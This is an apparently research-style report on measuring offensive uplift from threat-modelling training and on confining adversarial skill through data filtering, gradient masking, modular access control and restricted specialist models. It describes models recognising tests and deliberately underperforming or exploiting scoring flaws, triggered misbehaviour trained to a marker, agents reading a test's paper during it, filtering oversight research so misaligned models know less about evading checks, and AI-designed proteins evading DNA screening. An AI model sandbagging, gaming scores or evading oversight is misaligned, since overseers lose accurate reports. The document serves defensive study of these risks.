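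Two training runs of the same course can produce slightly different models, and testing on more tasks does not remove that variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that compares two samples of the same model, where there is no true difference to find. Researchers could adapt it by training two control copies with different random starting points. If those copies differed by 5 points, an 8-point gap between courses would be weak evidence that the courses differ in effect, and the researchers would need several training runs of each course.

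### Ratios, several fields and proof of no effect

The transfer ratio is less certain than the uplift because it combines the errors in two gaps. Even with 580 independent offensive tasks and 580 defensive ones per copy, the 95% interval for the hypothetical ratio of 0.5 would run from about 0.15 to 1. That interval may be too wide to decide whether to run a course, since a developer might accept a ratio of 0.15 but reject a ratio of 1.

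Testing offence and defence in five fields produces ten comparisons. If the training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant 40% of the time. This problem is common in AI tests. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

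Researchers can avoid the problem by naming one main outcome before they see any results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such preregistration as best practice. If all ten comparisons matter equally, researchers can instead require stronger evidence for each, but a simple correction would raise the number of tasks needed per copy from 580 to about 990.

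A developer may instead want to show that its course adds nothing to offence. It then has to set in advance the largest gain it would tolerate, and show that the true gain is probably below that limit. A non-significant gap is not enough, because a small test misses all but large effects. If the limit is 3 points and the course truly adds nothing, the developer would need about 3,200 independent tasks per copy for an 80% chance of showing that the gain is below the limit, many more than it would need to detect an 8-point gain.

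### What could distort the result

A large experiment can still give the wrong answer if the tests are badly chosen. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 96% on Cybench, so the benchmark could barely distinguish them. This problem, called saturation, can also distort the transfer ratio. If the defensive tests were so easy that a real gain of 16 points showed up as 4, the ratio would rise from 0.5 to 2. Tests that are too hard also hide differences. Researchers should try the tasks on the untrained copy, keep those it solves some of the time, and add harder ones to leave room for the trained copies to improve. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards agency NIST, describe statistical models that estimate each task's difficulty, which could help with this selection.

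If refusals count as failures, a model that refuses a task looks like one that can't do it. Suppose the control copy refused 18 of 100 offensive tasks and solved 36 of the other 82, or 44% of those it attempted. If the threat-modelling copy refused none and solved 44, the whole 8-point gap could come from a difference in willingness. A security course might well cause such a difference by making requests about attacks seem normal. Researchers should therefore switch off external filters, give all the copies the same training not to refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and count any remaining refusals separately. They should also test copies without this extra training, because a change in willingness matters in its own right.

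Contamination means that a model has already seen the test tasks or their solutions. If all three copies saw them during their original training, every score rises, and the effect may partly cancel out when the copies are compared. It does not cancel out if only the threat-modelling course contains them. A course full of past break-ins could easily include flaws that the tests use. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute, advises developers to avoid such overlap and measure any that remains. Private tasks, or flaws discovered after the course was complete, are safer to test with. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST now runs a testing programme that withholds its data from models before testing, though it will start with models that process images as well as text.

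Threat-modelling training makes test results harder to interpret, because it teaches a model to check for observers. The threat-modelling copy might recognise tests more often than the control copy and deliberately underperform on offensive tasks, which would hide some of the uplift. It might also be better at finding and exploiting flaws in the scoring, which would exaggerate its gains. The International Network recommends reporting any sign that a model recognises a test, but warns that a model may recognise one without saying so.

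Researchers can run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and check whether the gap between copies changes. They can also fine-tune each copy on a few good solutions, which often recovered hidden abilities in experiments with password-locked models. If a model may still be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a cautious upper estimate of its ability. To deal with cheating, researchers can cut off internet access where the task does not need it and search the records for successes achieved by bypassing the task.

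The easiest mistake is probably to elicit the control copy too weakly. A team that spends weeks finding good prompts for its threat-modelling copy, then gives the same prompts to the control, may credit the course with gains that came from tuning the prompts. Each copy should get the same budget for prompts, tools and attempts, including enough attempts to compare pass@k. The International Network says scoring should always be the same, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to tune the prompts and keeping the rest for the final test. In the invented experiment, 290 tasks for the final test could therefore mean preparing about 1,000 or more in total, though with that many tasks, a smaller share may be enough for tuning.

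The control copy should also get a written instruction to do threat modelling. If the instruction closes most of the gap, the course mainly elicited an existing ability. Even with equal effort at elicitation, all the copies may perform below their best. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because better tools and methods keep appearing.

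### Official definitions of uplift

Governments and developers usually define uplift as what a model adds for a person who might misuse it, so their baselines differ from a control copy.

| Source | What it measures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| International Network, 2026 | Whether AI meaningfully improves a user's ability to carry out a task | The "status quo", such as an internet search |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025 draft | The additional or new risk of misuse, which it calls marginal risk | Tools that attackers already have, including existing AI models |
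| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, biology | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, AI research | Help equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for high cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. The threshold doesn't specify a baseline date. The lowest biology tier in the Frontier Governance Framework uses another comparison, with public information or search engines.

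These definitions concern people as well as models, so a model's test scores alone cannot show whether they are met. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that many tasks are hard to separate into a person's part and an AI system's part, in which case researchers have to test the two together, as in Hong's biology trial.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose an attacker simply passes each offensive task in the invented example to the threat-modelling copy, which succeeds 44% of the time. He would succeed 5% of the time without AI and 41% of the time with the best model already available to him.

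| Compared with | Success rate | Uplift | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 39 points | How much to prepare for attacks that use AI |
| The best AI already available | 41% | 3 points | Whether to release this model |
| The same model without further training | 30% | 14 points | Whether the trained model needs stronger safeguards than the original |
| The same model with control training | 36% | 8 points | Whether to teach threat modelling instead of another subject |

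A developer could truthfully report any of these figures for the same model. Comparing a model with existing AI is reasonable when deciding whether to release it, because withholding it protects people less if attackers can get one almost as good. But this baseline rises with every release. If ten successive models each add 3 points to the last, attackers gain 30 points, although no single release looks dangerous. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 avoids this problem for biology.

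Neither baseline measures the effect of a threat-modelling course. A model could cross a threshold for dangerous capability because of general progress even if the course added nothing, or stay below it even if the course greatly improved the model's ability to attack. Once a developer has trained the three copies, however, adding an existing public model to the tests requires no further training. The developer could then use the same set of tasks to report both what the course added and what releasing the model would add.

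## Trials of methods for confining adversarial skill

If the three-copy experiment found a large offensive uplift from threat modelling, a developer might still want defenders to have the skill while keeping it from everyone else. Vetted access controls who uses a model, and inoculation prompting tries to stop bad behaviour learned in training from spreading to the model's other behaviour. Both leave the ability in the model, so a thief who copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) still gets it. Other methods try to keep the ability out of the model or confine it to a part the developer can remove. Anthropic said it had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skill selectively but did not explain how. The published trials are more informative, though most concern biology or medicine and use models much smaller than commercial ones.

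### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Data filtering means removing text on a subject before a model trains on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology that might help someone build a biological weapon. The filter first searched every document for terms on a blocklist that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Over 90% of the training documents passed this check and skipped further review. A small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, screened the rest and removed what it classified as hazardous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

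The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the documents. On the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

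Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models remained substantially resistant to learning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful subject. It failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

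This resistance is impressive compared with the alternatives, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run it could cheaply run it for longer. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, because the datasets and tests that included their biology material cost over $200,000 to make. A hacker would have less trouble getting training material, since many descriptions of exploits are public and a model can practise endlessly against an automatic checker.

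Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a particular research paper, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summary. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summary, but an attacker who both supplied it and fine-tuned the model got past every combination of defences. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little in such cases. They also suggest that a developer running a model on its own servers could make use of this weakness by filtering the training data, then letting the model consult a restricted library when it works for a trusted user.

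Training models on false information worked no better than leaving the hazardous documents out. The team had another model rewrite those documents with wrong facts and mixed the rewritten versions into the training text. The models often did better on the test as a result, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

Other trials suggest that the effect of filtering depends on how fine the filter is. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that filtering text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of the training data cut a model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third. Anthropic used a smaller classifier because its most accurate one was too expensive to run on all the training text.

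In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words and word fragments) from training data instead of whole documents, citing GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of related biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew. The model trained on token-filtered text scored around chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

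### Why a reasoning skill is harder to filter out

Even hazardous biology, which has a distinctive vocabulary, is hard to separate from harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that one of O'Brien's filters caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) explains that a keyword search can remove specific facts or events, but removing an abstract concept takes a filter that uses a language model.

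Adversarial reasoning is even more abstract. A writer can discuss how someone might get past a defence in a detective story, a chess book, an accident report or a commentary on tax law. Filtering out all of these texts would damage ordinary reasoning, but filtering out only security manuals would leave the adversarial reasoning in place. Token filtering doesn't solve this, because the reasoning is usually spread over a whole passage and no single word identifies it.

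The skill can also return after filtering. Shostack's four questions fit in a few lines of a prompt, and a filtered model that can use a scientific summary can presumably use a short procedure too. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to find flaws through practice, without any text about attacks. General training in programming seems to produce much of the skill, as it apparently did in Claude Opus 5.

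O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, than on general tendencies. This would explain why other researchers had less success when they filtered out toxic text. Their models sometimes became easier to trick into misbehaving, possibly because a model has to understand bad behaviour to resist it. Adversarial reasoning is a skill, but like a tendency, it draws on a wide variety of text. This suggests that filtering would work badly on it, but none of these trials tried to remove a reasoning skill.

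A model's lack of knowledge affects refusals differently from defence. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered one did, so a model doesn't need to know the answer to a question to recognise that it is forbidden. Defence is harder because the model has to recognise an attack that nobody has labelled for it. A model that knows nothing about how pathogens cause disease could refuse to discuss them, but it would be little use for spotting a dangerous order at a laboratory.

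### Removing texts about oversight

Some researchers want to filter text about how developers monitor their models out of training data, in the hope that a model with bad aims would know less about the checks it had to evade. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposed removing documents that describe a model's internal workings or the methods for catching a misaligned one. The crudest version would drop the main alignment forums and a large share of machine-learning papers. In 2025, Redwood Research published another such proposal, Alek Westover's *Should AI Developers Remove Discussion of AI Misalignment from AI Training Data?*

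Westover also tested the idea with O'Brien, Spencer Kitts and Cameron Tice. They trained models from scratch, some with and some without text about strategies for subverting oversight and the defences against them. The models trained on filtered data knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. This is encouraging evidence that a filter can separate the two subjects. However, a model that knows less about subversion is not necessarily worse at it, and a capable model might work out the same strategies for itself.

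The main drawback of filtering is that a model that has read little about misalignment would be a poor assistant to safety researchers. In a forum discussion of their pretraining experiment, Tice and colleagues said they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. They feared that it would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, which would harm automated alignment research and advice to policymakers. In the experiment, adding stories about well-behaved AI also reduced misaligned choices much more than filtering did.

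A developer could use an unfiltered model for safety research and a filtered one for everything else. But the safety research model might help design the monitoring, where a model with bad aims could do particular damage, so the filter would be missing where it was most needed. Filtering would also do little to limit an agent with internet access, which could look up the missing material. The agents that attacked Hugging Face read the published paper on their test while taking it.

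Another trial that O'Brien describes keeps the troubling text in the training data but tries to limit its influence. The researchers trained Nemotron 120B, an open-weight model, on invented documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a special mode, signalled by a new marker. They report that the misbehaviour stayed largely tied to the marker. If that holds up, a model could learn how AI goes wrong without acting on it in normal use. The experiments with insecure code are a reason for caution, because bad behaviour reappeared when a prompt merely resembled the training text.

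### Steering a subject into a removable part

When developers filter training data, their decision to include or remove a subject applies to every user's model. They could instead teach the subject but confine what is learned to one part of the model.

This is difficult because training normally spreads knowledge of a subject throughout the model. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to change every parameter so that the model would predict the text better. Each batch normally changes the whole model. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which blocks some of these changes depending on the subject of the text. Shilov and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested a refined version called selective gradient masking. Their main test removed knowledge of biology from a small model trained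 on Wikipedia.

1. Before training, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology. It consisted of one of the layer's 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.
2. When an article was labelled as biology, the whole model read it, but the program set the gradients to zero everywhere outside the reserved part. Only that part learned from the article.
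3. For a random tenth of the other articles, the program switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it.
4. The remaining nine-tenths of the other articles trained the whole model in the ordinary way.
5. After training, the researchers set every parameter in the reserved part to zero.

In practice, most of the biology in articles on other topics still ends up in the reserved part, even though step 4 lets those articles change any part of the model. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in a subject, the gradients from similar text are strongest there, an effect that Cloud's team called absorption.

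Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had effectively leaked into the rest of the model. With data filtering, all the Spanish text the filter missed would have counted as leaked.

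In the Wikipedia test, the researchers compared their method with two filters and with an unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. They then fine-tuned each model until its knowledge of biology matched that of an ordinary model.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
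| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The original training text contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and restoring the knowledge took about two-thirds of that amount. By that standard, the removal was nearly complete. The masked model also had less biology knowledge than either filtered model at any given level of general knowledge, and it kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the stricter filter removed. It needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general knowledge.

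The model had only 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text but did not test whether it could do anything useful with biology. They also expect the method to be vulnerable, as filtering is, when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt.

### Modules for authorised users

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, gives each layer of the model a large core and a small module for each restricted subject. The developer can switch each module on or off for each customer. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

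When an 800-million-parameter model trained on virology text, its core and its virology module were both active. Training always updated the module but updated the core only half the time. Updating the core more often would have taught the model virology better but isolated that knowledge less. On a fifth of the general text, the program also activated a random module so that the core learned to work with or without an active module.

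Four modules allow 16 combinations from a single training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. The model kept its performance on retained subjects when several modules were active. In the main experiment, which compared five combinations, GRAM came close to filtering's results with a fifth of the training compute.

Roland and colleagues express their results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means that a model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model does at the end of its training, and 0.5 means as well as the ordinary model did halfway through. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. GRAM clearly did better, presumably because of absorption, but a ratio of 0.60 still leaves substantial ability to predict text on those subjects. At this model size, much of that ability probably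 comes from knowing ordinary language. GRAM suppressed removed subjects more strongly as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers had the resources for only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

The test of whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge was also fairly undemanding. It used about half a million tokens of text, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues say it represents an attacker with limited resources.

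The evidence is weaker than it looks for the cybersecurity module, which matters most for adversarial skill. The module learned from academic papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers, but not whether it could find or exploit a flaw. The core learned from a large collection of ordinary code. If much of a model's hacking ability comes from general programming, much of it would remain in the core after the security module was switched off. In the simple model of the overlap, a module might hold the attacker's own skills (A), but the core would still learn many of the shared ones (S). Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a restricted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

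A deliberate course in threat modelling would in one respect be easier to isolate than web text, because the developer who writes it knows which examples belong to it and doesn't need a classifier to identify them. The developer could label every lesson correctly and send them all to a dedicated module. Testing the model's attack and defence skills with the module on and off would then show roughly what the module adds, without training a second large model. But much of the course would probably consist of reinforcement learning after pretraining, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives that stage.

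Who controls the switch also matters. When the model runs on the developer's servers, a customer cannot turn on a module that their account does not include. A thief who copied the full model would get every module and could restore a subject without any training. A developer that publishes its model's weights would therefore have to delete the restricted modules first.

### A separate specialist model

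OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its released models, which avoids the problem of dividing one model into parts. No jailbreak of the public model can reach what GPT-Red learned from its special training. However, the public model still has whatever attacking skill it gained from general training.

Theft of the specialist would be worse than theft of a filtered model, because the thief would have a model that already had the skill to attack and would not refuse, and nobody could withdraw the copy. The copy would also probably become more valuable, because Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust public model to provide better training for the next attacker. The specialist therefore needs stronger security than the models it protects, even though it has far fewer users.

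The specialist's outputs need protection as well. A model rewarded for resisting attacks is exposed to them but doesn't practise writing them. Training a model to reproduce the specialist's attacks, along with the reasoning behind them, would be much riskier. In the maths experiments, small models learned a great deal by imitating a stronger model's solutions. The skill could also transfer by accident if a company published a large set of attacks to help other defenders, because the text could end up in the training data of models that the company doesn't control. Publishing a detector, or examples without the reasoning, would reveal less.

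### Boundaries in fraud detection and content moderation

Outside cybersecurity, the boundary has to follow what each kind of user needs to do. The table gives one plausible arrangement for each field.

| Field | What ordinary users get | What stays restricted | Who would have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | A warning about a suspicious message | Trial scams and detailed risk scores | Fraud teams at banks and phone companies |
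| Content moderation | A decision and the rule behind it | Ways of rewording banned material to pass the filter | The platform's safety staff and outside auditors |
| Biosecurity | Approval or refusal of a DNA order | Dangerous designs that evade screening, and the code for making them | Screening companies and vetted researchers |

A bank that wants to anticipate new scams could use a specialist model to invent them, then train a small classifier on the results. Customers would see only the classifier's warnings, so they would have no access to the model that writes scams. Filtering scams out of a model's training data works poorly because many consist of ordinary persuasion under a false name, which leaves little distinctive text to remove. A fraudster can also paste a successful example into the prompt. Even if the bank restricts the specialist to its fraud team, that team may have hundreds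 of staff, and one dishonest employee could sell the scams it writes. The bank could reduce that risk by logging every request and limiting how many scams each person can generate.

The case against filtering is stronger for content moderation. A moderator's model has to recognise coded insults and disguised recruitment for violent groups, so it needs to have read such material. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's model, which had been trained on text filtered for harmful content. They found that it did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models and was vulnerable to attacks that put a few examples in the prompt. A better boundary would let anyone use the model to judge offensive material, but let only the platform's safety staff ask which rewording would get past it.

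Moderation also raises the question of who decides what counts as harmful. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* warns that governments can use these methods to suppress information. It cites a 2024 Financial Times report on Chinese AI companies that filter out "problematic" information and compile keywords for forbidden subjects, such as inciting the subversion of state power. Altering public data can also change other developers' models without those developers knowing. Outside auditors should therefore be able to see which subjects a company has removed or restricted, even if they can't see the dangerous material.

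### Testing the screening of DNA orders

Many companies make DNA to order, and screening software compares each order with the sequences of known toxins and dangerous viruses. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could help a customer get around this check. The researchers also had to fix the weakness and decide what to publish.

The team used freely available AI protein-design tools to rewrite dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked different, but their predicted structures suggested that they might still work. This is a little like paraphrasing a banned text to fool a program that searches for exact phrases. The researchers generated tens of thousands of variants on a computer and ran them through several companies' screening software, which missed many of them. They did not make the dangerous proteins, so the study did not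 establish which variants would work.

Before publishing, the team helped the software's developers improve it. The updated software caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. That is a large improvement, but an attacker needs only one working design that the software still misses.

The published paper explained the weakness and the repair, but the team withheld the most sensitive data and code, so readers learn that AI can disguise a dangerous protein without getting a tested collection of disguises. The team gave the withheld material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that sorts it into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want access must identify themselves, state their intended use, and accept conditions on how they use the material.

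This arrangement confines the results of adversarial reasoning but cannot confine the skill. The design tools were already public, so an expert group could repeat much of the work. Withholding the collection denies them a short cut and makes the work harder for people with less expertise. It also keeps the collection out of the public text used to train future language models, so developers do not need to find it and filter it out.

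Most of the repair was also in place before the public learned about the weakness, which made the published description less useful to an attacker. A screening company could go further and train a model on the restricted variants, but it would have to protect that model as carefully as the data. Anyone who could submit unlimited designs might discover which ones pass, so the company would need to verify its customers and limit their attempts. For research that needs a language model, the restricted library that O'Brien and colleagues suggest would fit the same tiers. The variants would be kept out of the model's training data, and the model could read them only while working for someone with permission.
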